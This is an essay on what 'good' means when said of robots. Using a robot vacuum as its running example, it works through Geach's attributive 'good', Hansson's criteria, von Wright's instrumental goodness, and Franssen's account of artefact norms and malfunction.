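# What "good" means when applied to robots

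## What is being asked when someone calls a robot good?

People call a robot good when it does its job well, when it acts rightly, or when it does what they expected. Two people can therefore agree that a robot is good and mean different things. Telling these meanings apart takes some philosophy of value, which studies how words like "good" work, and some attention to what robots are.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner clears the crumbs from under the kitchen table, stops short of a cat asleep on the rug, and gets back to its charger before guests arrive. One person looks at the floor and says, "It cleans well." Another, who saw the cat, thinks, "It did the right thing." The owner, who had been worrying about the guests, tells them, "It did what I hoped."

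Someone who says a robot vacuum "cleans well" is judging its functional goodness, meaning that it does well what such a machine is for, without unwanted effects. "It did the right thing" is a moral judgment. At its most modest, it concerns only moral goodness of conduct, which is the rightness of an action regardless of the motive or inner state behind it. Moral goodness of character also requires right reasons and stable dispositions, which hardly anyone would attribute to a vacuum cleaner. "It did what I hoped" expresses expectation-relative goodness, meaning that the machine met or exceeded what a particular person expected of it. Hoping differs slightly from expecting, but in both cases the standard is in the owner's mind.

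These judgments can differ for the same robot. A vacuum with weak suction may still stop for every cat. If an owner who dislikes the neighbour's cat hopes the vacuum will run at it, and it does, he gets what he hoped for, but the result isn't right. A buyer who expected little from a cheap model may be delighted with a floor that a stricter judge would call dirty.

*Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) makes a version of this division for robotics. It sorts the behaviour of robots in public places into layers, using a town council's path-cleaning robot as the example. The lowest layer is correct functioning, which means that the path ends up clean. The next is behaviour within regulations, such as keeping off private property, and the highest is pro-social behaviour, such as stopping "politely" to let someone walk past. The scheme leaves out what the owner or the passer-by expected.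 The feeble vacuum that stops for cats is considerate even though it cleans badly, which is a reason to doubt that each layer depends on the one below, as the image of layers may suggest.

### Why "good" needs a noun

Much of the modern discussion of "good" goes back to the philosopher Peter Geach, who divided adjectives into two logical types in *Good and Evil* (1956). He called "red" predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". An adjective is attributive when the phrase can't be split this way. "Big" is attributive because, if a big flea were simply a flea and also big, it would have to be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach's thesis was that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so the standard for "good" depends on the noun it goes with.

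In his example, you can see the colour of a distant object but not what it is, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together, you know that it is a red car. You could not pool information in this way to learn that something is a good car, because you cannot tell that the object is good without knowing what it is.

The same point gives a test, which takes the form of an argument:

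> This is a good K.
> Every K is an L.
> So this is a good L.

A red car is a red vehicle because a car is a vehicle, but the same inference fails with "good". Geach's example was chess. A chess move is a human act, yet a good chess move need not be a good human act, since a player might make a brilliant move purely to humiliate a child. The same is true of a robot vacuum. Cleaning is something the machine does, and a thorough pass over the rug is good cleaning, but it was not a good thing to do if the vacuum ran over the cat's tail. So "it cleans well" does not imply "it did the right thing", even when both describe the same thirty seconds.

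Geach concluded that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". A noun is always implied, and when the speaker leaves it out, the hearer has to supply it. He imagined someone who overhears a conversation in a country house about "Seggie" and cannot follow it without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. Owners of robot vacuums often name them, and a visitor who hears that "Dusty was very good today" has much the same problem until she learns whether Dusty is a child, a dog or an appliance.

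Other philosophers think that some things are simply good, not just good as things of a particular kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls this goodness simpliciter, and traditional utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the most good, appeals to it. The dispute continues, but the analysis of "good robot" mostly doesn't depend on settling it. Someone who praises a vacuum cleaner is rarely claiming that the world is better for containing it, and Geach's account of the ordinary use, in which the meaning of "good" depends on the noun, can be right even if the word has another use.

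Geach argued that "good" is not ambiguous, even though its standard changes with the noun it describes. He compared it to "square of" in arithmetic. You double 2 to get its square but treble 3, so no single multiplier works for every number, yet "square of" still names one operation. In the same way, "good" has one meaning and yields a different standard for each noun. Geach added that this standard does not depend on anyone's tastes. A person who cared nothing for cricket could still learn what a good batting wicket is, and calling someone a good burglar does not commend him. By the same reasoning, a person who loathes robot vacuums can admit that a particular one is good.

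The owner's hopes for the afternoon are not part of what "vacuum cleaner" means, so on Geach's account, "it did what I hoped" either relies on another noun (a good *purchase*, perhaps) or is not yet a judgment that the machine is good. His analysis fits functional goodness more comfortably than expectation-relative goodness.

### A category or a point of view

Moral goodness fits in a different way again, which a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson helps explain. *The dual nature of technological concepts* (Hansson 2002) groups value statements by how they specify their criteria. Some leave the criteria unspecified, as in "Her decision was very good." Viewpoint-specified statements name the point of view from which the speaker is judging, as in "Her decision was morally good", or when someone says that a way of building a bridge is aesthetically better than most but economically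 not good at all. Category-specified statements apply the standards of a category the thing belongs to, as in "This is a good pen." Another example is "She is a good engineer but a bad mother", where the same woman belongs to two categories and meets the standards of only one.

A viewpoint usually picks out a single dimension, whereas a category brings many criteria. Hansson noted that the list of criteria is probably never complete. Few people would list "does not leak toxic substances" among the criteria for a good camera, but they would add it if they came across a camera that leaked. Similarly, a buyer may not think to require that a robot vacuum avoid spreading a puppy's mess through the house until one does.

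A phrase can specify both a viewpoint and a category, as in Hansson's example, "She is a morally good banker." The viewpoint seems to dominate. The woman must be a banker and morally good, but it is much less clear that she must be good at banking. A scrupulous banker who loses money could qualify. Similarly, a "morally good robot" must be a robot and morally good, whatever that would take, but it may clean badly. "Good robot" is category-specified, so the standards are those for robots, or for the sort of robot under discussion. If an owner watching her robot clean just says "good", her remark is unspecified. Hansson thought that many such remarks are implicitly category-specified, so that a good decision is good *as a decision*. The owner might be judging the floor, the robot or the way it steered around the cat.

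There is something odd in the banker example if one comes to it from Geach. On Hansson's reading "morally good banker" splits into "is a banker" and "is morally good", which is just how "red car" behaves and how "good car" does not. Geach had a reply available, since he took "Seggie is good", when Seggie is a man, to mean that Seggie is a good man. The moral standard then comes from the noun "man" or "human being", which goes unspoken. For a banker this works, because every banker is a human being. A robot is not one, so if the moral standard comes from that noun, "morally good robot" has nowhere to get its standard from. Either moral goodness is a viewpoint that one can take on anything that acts, or someone has to find the missing noun. (Geach himself admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" was harder to explain than the others, and it became the subject of a dispute with R. M.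 Hare.)

Hansson also found a limit to Geach's test. He argued that a good compass saw *is* a good saw, and a good zoologist is a good scientist. The inference holds when the narrower category only specifies the function of the wider one more precisely. It does not hold for other subcategories, so a good cheap saw need not be a good saw. Nor does it hold for "bad", since a bad flutist who plays the harp well is not a bad musician. Whether a good robot vacuum is a good robot therefore depends on whether "robot" names a function, as "saw" does.

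### Good for a robot

People also say that a machine is good *for a robot*, which adds a complication. Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good* (2025), points out that "good" depends on a comparison class as well as on the category named by the noun, the dependence Geach described. Any adjective that comes in degrees has a comparison class. For example, Simon may be a large ant but not a large animal, because the other ants are small and many other animals are not.

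Whether we should call something good can depend both on what we are assessing it as and on what we are comparing it with. Schroeder's example is a particularly well-made plastic spoon. Compared with other pieces of plastic, it may be a good spoon, but it needn't be an especially good one compared with all spoons, since steel ones may be better. Nor need it be a good knife, even compared with other pieces of plastic. When we call it a good spoon for a piece of plastic, "spoon" is what we are assessing it as, and "piece of plastic" gives the comparison class. Comparatives don't need a comparison class, so if Simon is larger than Sal, he is larger whether we think of them as ants or as animals. But whether Sue is better than Huw still depends on whether we are asking about dancing or music.

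In "It's a good vacuum cleaner, for a robot", the category is vacuum cleaners and the comparison class is robots, so the speaker may believe that a person with an ordinary upright would remove more dirt from the carpet. Two reviewers can give the same machine opposite verdicts and both be right, if one compares it with robots and the other with all vacuum cleaners. Moral remarks can work the same way. Someone who says that the vacuum behaves well for a machine is still judging its behaviour, but only against that of other machines, which set a lower standard.

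Even both of these may not settle the standard. Schroeder reports Szabó's argument that people can use "good dancer" to rank the same dancers by different standards in different contexts. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) gives a similar but plainer example, that nobody can tell whether a knife is good without knowing whether you want to butter bread or butcher a deer. The paper applies this to machines that fetch things for an elderly person. A care robot responsible for her health should probably refuse to bring her wine. A grabber, the stick with a claw that extends a person's reach, should simply grab, and few users would want it to raise ethical objections.

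If Szabó is right, the noun is a strong clue to the standard but does not always settle it. A family with a newborn may rank robot vacuums by how quiet they are, and a family with two shedding dogs by how much hair they pick up, though both ask for "a good robot vacuum". If context can help set the standard, what an owner wants from the machine may be part of that context, so her hopes may matter more than they seemed to on Geach's account. It would still take an argument to show that anything she happens to hope for counts.

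### What a robot is

The noun in "good robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), which premiered in Prague in 1921. In a 1933 newspaper article, translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek recalled that he had thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři* but found it a bit literal. His brother Josef suggested *Roboti*, from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, the original robots were made of an artificial living substance and were neither metallic nor mechanical. Today they would probably be called androids.

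Two characters in the play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* disagree about what makes a robot good. In the English version (Čapek, 1923), the factory's general manager, Domin, asks a visitor, Helena Glory, what sort of worker is best "from a practical point of view". She suggests the one who is most honest and hard-working. He says it is the cheapest, the one with the smallest requirements. In Hansson's terms, Domin has specified both a category (worker) and a viewpoint (practical), but Helena still answers with a virtue of persons. She also begins to say that the town council at home "bought" some robots as street-sweepers, then corrects herself to "engaged them for work", but Domin insists on "bought".

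ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the current international standard for technical terms in the field, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". ("Actuated" means that it has motors or something similar to move its parts.) It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A service robot is one that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. ISO lists cleaning among such tasks in personal use, so the vacuum is both a robot and a service robot. ISO's draft of a new edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition of "robot" word for word. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026.

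According to Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, many researchers avoid a precise definition of "robot" because people call so many different things robots and because some common definitions include smartphones. Those who do offer a definition usually describe an embodied machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them to perform some task. A common formula is "sense, plan, act". The Roomba, a robot vacuum, qualifies because it detects a chair leg and moves around it to continue vacuuming, even though it doesn't look like a robot from science fiction.

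None of these definitions supplies much of a standard. A machine that rolled back and forth in an empty garage all night would be performing locomotion. Hansson conjectured that every technological category, even one as broad as "plank", has a standard of quality attached to it, and "robot" would be a hard case for that conjecture. ISO does mention "intended tasks", but these differ from one sort of robot to the next. The draft edition adds a note that classifies robots by intended use as industrial, service or medical. So a good robot vacuum is a good robot only in a thin sense, and a person who calls a robot good nearly always means that it is good as a particular kind of robot.

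Often the narrower noun is "machine", "person" or "animal" rather than a kind of robot. A robot is an artefact that people buy, repair and throw away, which suggests "machine". Domin compares making robots to making a gasoline motor, which must have no tassels or ornaments. Yet a robot also carries out tasks without a person at the controls, and ISO proposes to grade autonomy partly by the "quality of decision-making", a phrase that could also appear in an employee's reference. That suggests "person", as does the history of the word "robot". A robot that finds its own way around the furniture, but has no speech or human shape, looks rather like an animal.

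*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) observes that an ordinary robot vacuum's movement alone can lead people to attribute agency to it, even though its maker claims no human likeness. The paper argues that a vacuum announcing "I love to vacuum!" would be a different matter. *Embracing Companion Technologies* (2020) summarises a study by Sung and colleagues in which people named their Roombas, renamed them to suit their personalities, showed them off to friends, and described a faulty one as "sick". Some owners saw the machine as "something like a pet" or a family member. The study is evidence of how some owners talk and feel, but it doesn't establish whether the standards for pets or relatives apply to the machine.

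The standards we use for pets or relatives might apply to a robot that is neither. Schroeder mentions that the lid of an ice cream tub might be a good Frisbee without being a Frisbee. If he is right, people can judge a robot vacuum by what they want from dogs without believing it is a dog.

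## When is a robot good as a machine?

A robot vacuum can clean a floor, amuse a cat or hold a door open, but only the cleaning makes it a good robot vacuum. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright explained why in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). In his terms, a thing has instrumental goodness if it serves some purpose well. To be a good thing of its kind, it must serve well a purpose that belongs to that kind. A hammer must be able to drive in nails to be a hammer at all, so a good hammer is one that drives them in well.

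Von Wright also distinguished "as a K good", which describes something that is a K and a good one, from "good as a K", which can describe something that isn't a K. *What is the Order Among the Varieties of Goodness?* (Wiggins, 2009) gives the example of a knife whose solid, heavy handle makes it good as a hammer, although it isn't a hammer and so isn't a good hammer. Similarly, a robot vacuum that fascinates a cat may be good as a cat toy without being one.

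Knowing a machine's purpose does not settle the standard for judging it. Von Wright separated what a person wants to do from how she wants to do it, which he called the "subjective setting" of the purpose. His example was a man who wants to carve meat into smooth slices. That a sharper knife cuts more smoothly is a causal claim, and it might be false for some materials. That the smoother-cutting knife is better follows logically from what the man wants. Similarly, stronger suction doesn't make a vacuum better on its own, but it may leave less grit in the rug, and the vacuum that leaves less is better for an owner who wants the grit gone.

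Does this make the judgment a matter of taste? Von Wright thought not, and he worked through four cases, which carry over easily to vacuums. One owner prefers her machine because its stronger suction gets more grit out. Another can't explain the difference but finds his rug cleaner. A third says that hers is better *for her*, because it is low enough to fit under her bed. All of them could be wrong, and measurements could show it. The fourth owner just likes the colour. He can't be wrong about that, but he isn't judging how well the machine serves its purpose either. (Liking and judging can be hard to separate in practice. A knife that feels pleasant in the hand may cause its owner to cut more smoothly, or it may only feel pleasant.)

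An owner's wishes can help set the standard for a good robot vacuum only when they concern how it cleans the floor, so her hope that it will annoy the neighbour's cat is irrelevant.

### A reason to use it

Von Wright's account leaves open why the goodness of a tool should matter to anyone. In *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), the Dutch philosopher Maarten Franssen argues that it matters because it gives people reasons to act. On his analysis, calling a drill good means that it has certain features and that these features give a person who wants something drilled a reason to use it. The condition about wanting something drilled is essential, because a good drill is still good when someone with nothing to drill has no reason to use it.

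Franssen adds that someone who wants the result has a reason to use an artefact only if they also know its "use plan" and meet its requirements. The plan covers the circumstances and abilities needed for successful use. A good car gives an adult a reason to drive to the supermarket, but it doesn't give a twelve-year-old a reason to drive to school. For an ordinary vacuum cleaner, much of the plan concerns the person pushing it. For a robot vacuum, most of the requirements concern the room. The user needs hardly any skill, but the cables have to be off the floor and the doors open.

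Having a reason to use something does not make it a good thing of its kind, though. In *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013), Franssen compares a nutcracker with a rock. Both may be good for cracking a particular nut, so someone who wants the nut has a reason to use either. Success makes the nutcracker a good nutcracker, but it does not make the rock a good rock or a good nutcracker. The difference lies in their history, since only the nutcracker was designed for cracking nuts. If a robot lawnmower happens to sweep leaves off the patio, its owner has a reason to send it there in autumn, but it is at most a good mower for sweeping leaves with, not a good leaf sweeper.

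It also matters whether the speaker means one machine or a whole model. A reviewer who recommends a robot vacuum is judging a type, Franssen's term for a particular design and manufacture. The owner is judging a token, her single copy, which may have a worn brush. Franssen points out that a type can be good even if every copy of it is now worn or broken. He denies that a whole functional kind, such as knives in general, can be good or poor, because "good" and "poor" compare things that do the same job. On this view, "knives are better at cutting than hammers are at hitting nails" is close to nonsense, and so is the claim that vacuum cleaners in general are good vacuum cleaners.

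The reasons in this analysis are practical. A knife's sharpness gives someone who wants to cut something a reason to use it, but has no bearing on whether he should use it to hurt someone. So the fact that a robot vacuum is good doesn't determine whether its owner morally ought to switch it on.

### Poor, bad and malfunctioning

Von Wright thought that "poor" and "bad", two opposites of "good", mean different things when applied to tools. A hammer whose handle snaps easily is *poor* because it doesn't serve its purpose well. A hammer that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood might be *bad*, which on his view means that it has unwanted features that show up in use. These features fall outside instrumental goodness altogether. Similarly, a robot vacuum that leaves crumbs behind is poor, while one that gets every crumb but scratches the parquet is bad.

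Von Wright knew that ordinary speakers don't keep to this distinction very strictly. It is still useful, because "functional goodness" includes the absence of unwanted effects and so is wider than his instrumental goodness. A vacuum that scratches the parquet could have all the instrumental goodness he had in mind and still lack functional goodness.

A malfunctioning vacuum differs from one that cleans poorly, since it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. If the motor has burnt out, it doesn't clean at all. This causes trouble for any theory that defines a kind by what its members can do. Von Wright held that a thing must be able to serve the purpose of a kind to belong to it, so a vacuum with a dead motor would no longer be a vacuum. Kroes (2012), in *Proper functions and technical artefact kinds*, raises the same problem about television sets, since a malfunctioning one wouldn't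 be a television set if function decided what a thing is.

Franssen avoids the problem by classifying things according to their design history. The dead vacuum is a vacuum because people designed and built it as one. Without a condition like this, he remarks, we could call a sugar cube a malfunctioning aeroplane because it has failed to fly anyone anywhere. Design can determine what kind of thing an object is even when the object performs very badly. Franssen once owned a pair of nearly useless nail scissors, and it was natural to call them extremely poor nail scissors rather than something else. Kroes's own solution distinguishes two sorts of function. The function that places an object in its kind stays with it, while the function that a community of users gives it can change. Flatirons are still flatirons in a community where everybody now uses them as doorstops.

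Losing an ability isn't always a malfunction. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, gives the example of a car that gets a cleaner engine. The car can no longer contribute as much to global heating, but nobody would say that it malfunctions, because heating the planet isn't what a car is for. For the same reason, a robot vacuum that no longer interests the cat after a software update isn't malfunctioning.

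It is sometimes unclear whether a machine has malfunctioned. Franssen doubts that a torch malfunctions when its battery runs down, since everyone knew that it eventually would. Another unclear case is a robot vacuum that stops at the edge of every black rug because its stair sensor reacts to dark surfaces as it does to a drop. If every vacuum of that model does this, nothing in the owner's has broken, though she may report a fault. Franssen thinks that malfunction hardly applies to types, so his analysis would make this a poor design rather than a malfunction, which seems right.

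Hansson and Franssen, the two philosophers who have contributed most to this part of the subject, disagree about whether a machine that does its job but has unwanted effects is malfunctioning. Hansson says it is, so a motor that vibrates too much is malfunctioning even if it turns at the required speed. He reports that Franssen, in a 2002 manuscript, disagreed about a similar case and held that a leaking pen is a bad pen but not a malfunctioning one. Franssen's published definition of 2006 makes this harder to maintain. He says that an artefact malfunctions if its features give a person a reason not to use it for its proper purpose, and inky fingers are surely a reason not to write with a pen. Elsewhere in the same article, however, he describes malfunction "in its usual sense" as being unable to perform the designed function at all, and a leaking pen can still write. The second description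 fits ordinary speech better. A vacuum that cleans well but drips oil on the carpet is a bad vacuum with something wrong with it, but most people would say "it isn't working" only about a machine that doesn't clean.

### Which of two vacuums is better?

If unwanted effects count, comparing machines becomes harder. Hansson started from a definition by Stan Godlovitch, who was writing about musical instruments and other tools in 1990. Godlovitch called one tool functionally superior to another if it meets three conditions:

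- **Yield:** it produces the intended results to at least the same extent.
- **Facility:** it makes those results easier to get, for instance because it is cheaper, simpler to master or more efficient.
- **Risk:** its unintended results are no worse.

Hansson kept the idea but rearranged it. He removed cost, because people naturally say "This is a good hammer, but it is too expensive". He moved ease of use into the yield condition. He also objected to the word "risk", because effects that are certain to occur matter too. This left two criteria for functional categories. The positive criterion is that the object does what it is supposed to do when someone operates it properly, and the negative one is that it has no unintended effects. The negative criterion is open-ended and depends on what else is available. If somebody invented a hammer that never hit its user's thumb, ordinary hammers would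 seem worse.

Suppose two vacuums cost the same and are equally easy to use. Vacuum A lifts 95% of the dust and breaks something once in 50 runs, while Vacuum B lifts 90% and breaks something once in 5,000 runs. Neither is functionally superior to the other, because A fails the risk condition and B fails on yield. Hansson's revision doesn't change this, because A is better by the positive criterion and B by the negative one.

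A and B aren't tied, either. Suppose the maker improves A so that it lifts 96% of the dust and breaks things as often as before. The new version is better than the old A. If the old A had been exactly as good as B, the new version would also be better than B, but it isn't, because it still breaks things far more often. Mathematicians call an ordering like this partial, since it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A third vacuum that lifted 95% and broke something once in 5,000 runs would rank above both A and B.

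To rank A against B, someone has to decide how to weigh breakages against dust. Suppose an owner values each extra percentage point of dust removed at one cent per run. A's extra cleaning is then worth five cents per run to her, but A also causes 0.0198 more breakages per run (0.02 minus 0.0002). Dividing five cents by 0.0198 gives about $2.53, so A is the better machine for her only if the average breakage costs less than that. This may well be true in a nearly empty flat where the vacuum sometimes knocks over a plastic cup, but it won't be in a house with glass on the low shelves. The owners of these two homes can disagree about which vacuum is better without either being mistaken about vacuums, because the meaning of "vacuum cleaner" doesn't settle how much a broken vase matters.

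A robot may have to meet a minimum standard to count as a good vacuum cleaner. With daily use, A breaks about seven things a year, while B breaks one thing in nearly fourteen years. Many people would say that a machine that breaks something every couple of months is not a good vacuum cleaner, however clean the floor. If B is good and A isn't, it would be strange to deny that B is better. So there may be fewer pairs of robots that can't be ranked than the two criteria suggest, at least where people agree on what is unacceptable.

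Von Wright could have ranked the two vacuums by calling A the better instrument and also a bad one. He thought that "good" and "poor" are often vague but "better" usually isn't. This works when there is a single quality to compare, such as the smoothness of a cut. It works for the vacuums only if breakages don't count towards how good an instrument is, and few people choosing a vacuum would find a ranking that ignores breakages much help.

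### What the test standards measure

Technical standards mostly measure a robot's performance and safety separately. IEC 62885-7, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2020, describes how to test household cleaning robots, including how much dust they remove from hard floors and carpets. Other standards cover their safety. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots, such as mobile servant robots and machines that carry people, and requires makers to identify hazards and reduce the risks. A robot could meet every requirement in ISO 13482 and still be poor at its job.

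Even when two robot arms are compared only on how well they reach a position, which one is better depends on how the factory uses them. ISO 9283, a 1998 standard for industrial robot arms, distinguishes accuracy from repeatability. The tester sends the arm to the same point thirty times. Accuracy is how close the average of the positions it reaches is to the commanded point, and repeatability is how tightly those positions cluster. An arm that always stops two millimetres to the left of the point is highly repeatable but not very accurate. This error may not matter if a worker taught the arm its positions by guiding it through them, because the arm will return to the same places, but it matters a good deal if the positions come from a computer drawing.

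Von Wright's distinction between tests by criteria and tests by symptoms helps in interpreting test results. Tests by criteria bear logically on how good someone is at an activity, while tests by symptoms only give evidence of it. Timing a runner over a distance is a test by criteria. Brilliant marks at medical school are a symptom, because they suggest but don't prove that someone will be a good doctor. Lifting test dust from a test carpet is close to a criterion for lifting dust from carpets, but it's a symptom for cleaning a particular home, with its chair legs and shoelaces.

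The distinction matters more for general-purpose humanoid robots, whose makers don't fix a single task. In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing, and the fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and forty minutes. The race tested running by criteria, but its result is at best a symptom, and perhaps a weak one, of usefulness in a warehouse. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 came closer to testing general usefulness. It set fifty household tasks in a simulated home and gave partial credit for partly finished ones. But an average over the fifty tasks counts them equally unless someone weights them differently, which is the same problem as with vacuums A and B, where there were only two criteria. A family that mainly needs help with laundry might do better with a robot that has a lower average.

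### Is "robot" a word like "saw"?

If a robot that vacuums well is therefore a good robot, general-purpose tests matter less, because each robot can be good by doing its own job well. By Hansson's rule, a good compass saw is a good saw, and a good vacuuming robot would likewise be a good robot if "robot" names a function. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't apply, because there is no general robot function of which vacuuming is a more specific version.

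Franssen (2014), in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, distinguishes functional kinds from structural kinds. A functional kind, such as "knife", groups things by what they are used for. A structural kind groups them by how they work, and perhaps by further details of how they are built. Franssen complains that philosophers often confuse the two and describe a clock as anything designed to tell the time, whatever is inside it. A sundial and a quartz watch have very little in common besides that function.

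"Robot" is arguably a functional term. It comes from a word for forced labour, and people build robots to get work done without doing it themselves. "Doing physical tasks without a person at the controls" sounds like a function, though a broad one, and vacuuming, welding and carrying trays would be more specific versions of it. Breadth alone doesn't disqualify it, since "tool" is also broad and people readily call a good saw a good tool.

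The opposing case starts from Franssen's analysis of "good K", which relies on there being some activity of K-ing whose result a person might want. People want things cut, drilled or ironed. It's much harder to name a result that people want from robots in general, as opposed to a clean floor from one robot or a welded door from another. The usual descriptions of robots also look structural. "Sense, plan, act" describes how a machine operates but not what it is for. In this respect "robot" resembles "electric", which describes how cars and toothbrushes are powered. We don't ask whether a good electric toothbrush is a good electric thing.

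A good robot vacuum is not necessarily a good vacuum cleaner, since an ordinary upright may clean much better. By Hansson's rule, then, adding "robot" to "vacuum cleaner" is like adding "cheap" to "saw", which doesn't make the function more specific. Someone could reply that "robot" does change the function, from cleaning floors to cleaning them unattended. But then, by the same rule, a good robot vacuum should be a good vacuum cleaner, which people who own both a robot and an upright sometimes deny.

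On balance, "robot" seems to be a mainly structural term that also implies a minimal function, working without help. An owner might say that her vacuum is a wonderful robot but cleans badly, meaning that it finds its charger and never gets stuck. By that standard, a good vacuuming robot is probably also a good robot, because a vacuum that kept getting stuck wouldn't be much good at cleaning unattended. A buyer who hears that a machine is a good robot learns only that it can work without help at some unspecified job.

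Franssen objects even to this modest inference. He thinks that asking whether a good bread knife is also a good knife is an ill-posed question. A good knife may be too sharp for opening the pages of an uncut book. A cheap or worn saw is the right one for cutting gypsum blocks, because the job would ruin a good saw, though he concedes that this matters less to someone who can afford a new saw every day. Similarly, the best robot vacuum for a room full of plaster dust may be an old one that no reviewer would recommend. Hansson might answer that the old vacuum is a good choice for that job but still a poor vacuum. But "good for sawing gypsum" does specify a function more precisely, so this answer needs a way to distinguish a proper subcategory from a passing use. If designers set out to make saws for gypsum, that would probably be enough to make gypsum saws a proper subcategory.

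The rule does not apply to "bad". A machine that both vacuums and mops may be a bad vacuuming robot without being a bad robot, just as a bad flutist who plays the harp well may not be a bad musician. Similarly, failing to fold shirts doesn't show that a humanoid is a bad humanoid, though failing at every task would be fairly strong evidence that it is.

### Landmines and armed robots

The word "good" doesn't fit some functional categories, even when their members do exactly what their designers intended. Hansson calls these categories unambiguously negative. A person who is good at killing people isn't a "good murderer", and Hansson thinks people "in civilized circles" would not speak of "a good landmine". But there is nothing wrong with calling part of a landmine good, such as a screw.

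He identifies such words by what "bad" means when applied to them. With most nouns, "bad" means that a thing falls short of the standard, so the worst cook in town can barely cook. With a negative noun, "bad" means that the thing fully fits the description, as the worst murderer in the country or a bad accident does.

"Weaponised robot" gives no clear result on this test. "A bad armed robot" could mean one that jams or one that is horribly effective, and which meaning a listener hears first may depend on what she thinks of such machines. Hunters and soldiers readily speak of good rifles, so "rifle" doesn't belong with "landmine" in ordinary English. Weaponised robots seem too varied to belong clearly with either. A bomb-disposal robot with a shotgun for disabling explosives may be closer to the rifle, while a robot designed to hunt down civilians is closer to the landmine, or worse.

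It is also unclear whether the ban on "good landmine" comes from the meaning of the words. Hansson admits that we easily understand a war criminal who uses the phrase. If so, there is a functional standard for landmines and he is applying it, and we are offended by the approval that "good" normally carries. An engineer could call an armed robot functionally good in a technical report, and a reader could accept that assessment while hoping that nobody ever builds another.

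Franssen argues that an artefact can be morally bad because of what its designers made it to do, but not merely because of how people use it. His main case is instruments of torture. On this view, a burglar who sends a robot vacuum through a window to map a house has put it to bad use without making it a bad artefact, while a machine designed for torture is a bad artefact even when nobody is using it. Franssen adds that the machine must work. A torture device so inept that it couldn't hurt anyone, and for which people later found some pleasant use, would hardly be a bad artefact. Getting better at its function can therefore make a machine morally worse, though this doesn't apply to a robot vacuum, which can do harm but doesn't do more harm by cleaning better.

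### More than a function

All these accounts, apart from Franssen's remarks on moral badness, tie the goodness of a machine closely to its function. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, argues that this is too narrow. He criticises a group of philosophers, including Franssen, who describe artefacts as physical objects with functions that people give them. Vaesen accepts that functions matter, but points out that designers and users have many other intentions that also shape the object.

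One of Vaesen's examples is a shop scale, the 1770, which the British firm W&T Avery introduced in 1983 and soon started to redesign. The new version, the A600 of 1986, weighed things just as the old one had. But it had four main components instead of eight, and workers could assemble it by adding every part from above, which made it cheaper to produce. To a manufacturer, Vaesen says, "this is a good screw" may mean that the screw meets an international standard and gives him a reason to start making it. Someone else may call a T-shirt good because the people who sewed it worked under decent conditions. If a reason to use a drill can make it good, then arguably a reason to produce a screw or buy a shirt can make those good too.

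Function theorists can reply that such remarks change what the speaker is judging. A factory manager who praises a robot vacuum for having few parts is calling it a good thing to manufacture. Its owner learns nothing from this about whether it is a good vacuum cleaner. Von Wright treated price similarly. Someone can buy the cheaper of two knives while admitting that the other is better, because he has other things to spend his money on and the cheaper knife better serves all his purposes taken together.

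Safety is a harder case for accounts that judge a machine by its function. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by directing X-rays at the client's face for four minutes at a time, often once a week for several months. It also caused skin cancer. Vaesen sees a dilemma. If safety isn't part of the function, the Tricho System performed its function well. If it is, then the Tricho System and a modern razor have different functions, and each may be good at its own, so we can't say that the razor is better. Writing safety into the function would also require an endless list of things a shaver must not do, such as electrocute its user, roar like an aeroplane or teleport whatever it touches.

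Hansson's two criteria offer a solution. He says unintended effects matter mostly to how good a thing is, and much less to what it is. A CD player that tends to explode is still a CD player, but a very bad one. Similarly, the Tricho System and the razor can share the function of removing hair, but the razor is better because it doesn't cause cancer. Nobody has to list every unintended effect, because "no unintended effects" covers them all, including those nobody has thought of yet. The same criterion would apply to a robot vacuum that cleaned perfectly but broadcast pictures of the bedroom.

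Vaesen also argues that Franssen would have to call Microsoft Word 1.0, from 1983, a good word processor today, because it still prepares documents. This seems unfair to Franssen, who says that someone who calls a knife good knows of worse ones. Word 1.0 works, but someone who knows today's programs would not call it good. Similarly, an early robot vacuum that bounced around at random could have been good when it was new and be poor now, although it cleans exactly as it did then.

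The wider claim that artefacts are more than their functions survives these replies. Houkes and Vermaas, two philosophers from the same tradition, argue in *Produced to Use* that an account of what artefacts are should be built on use plans rather than functions. But an account of what a robot vacuum *is* can include its price, its styling and its maker's business plan without making any of them part of what "good robot vacuum" means. The T-shirt example is harder to answer. Bad working conditions in a factory are not an effect of using the vacuum, and they don't change how well it cleans. A buyer who knows about them and refuses to call the machine good is probably making a moral judgment, and she needn't dispute anything in the test report.

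## Can a robot be good in the way a person is good?

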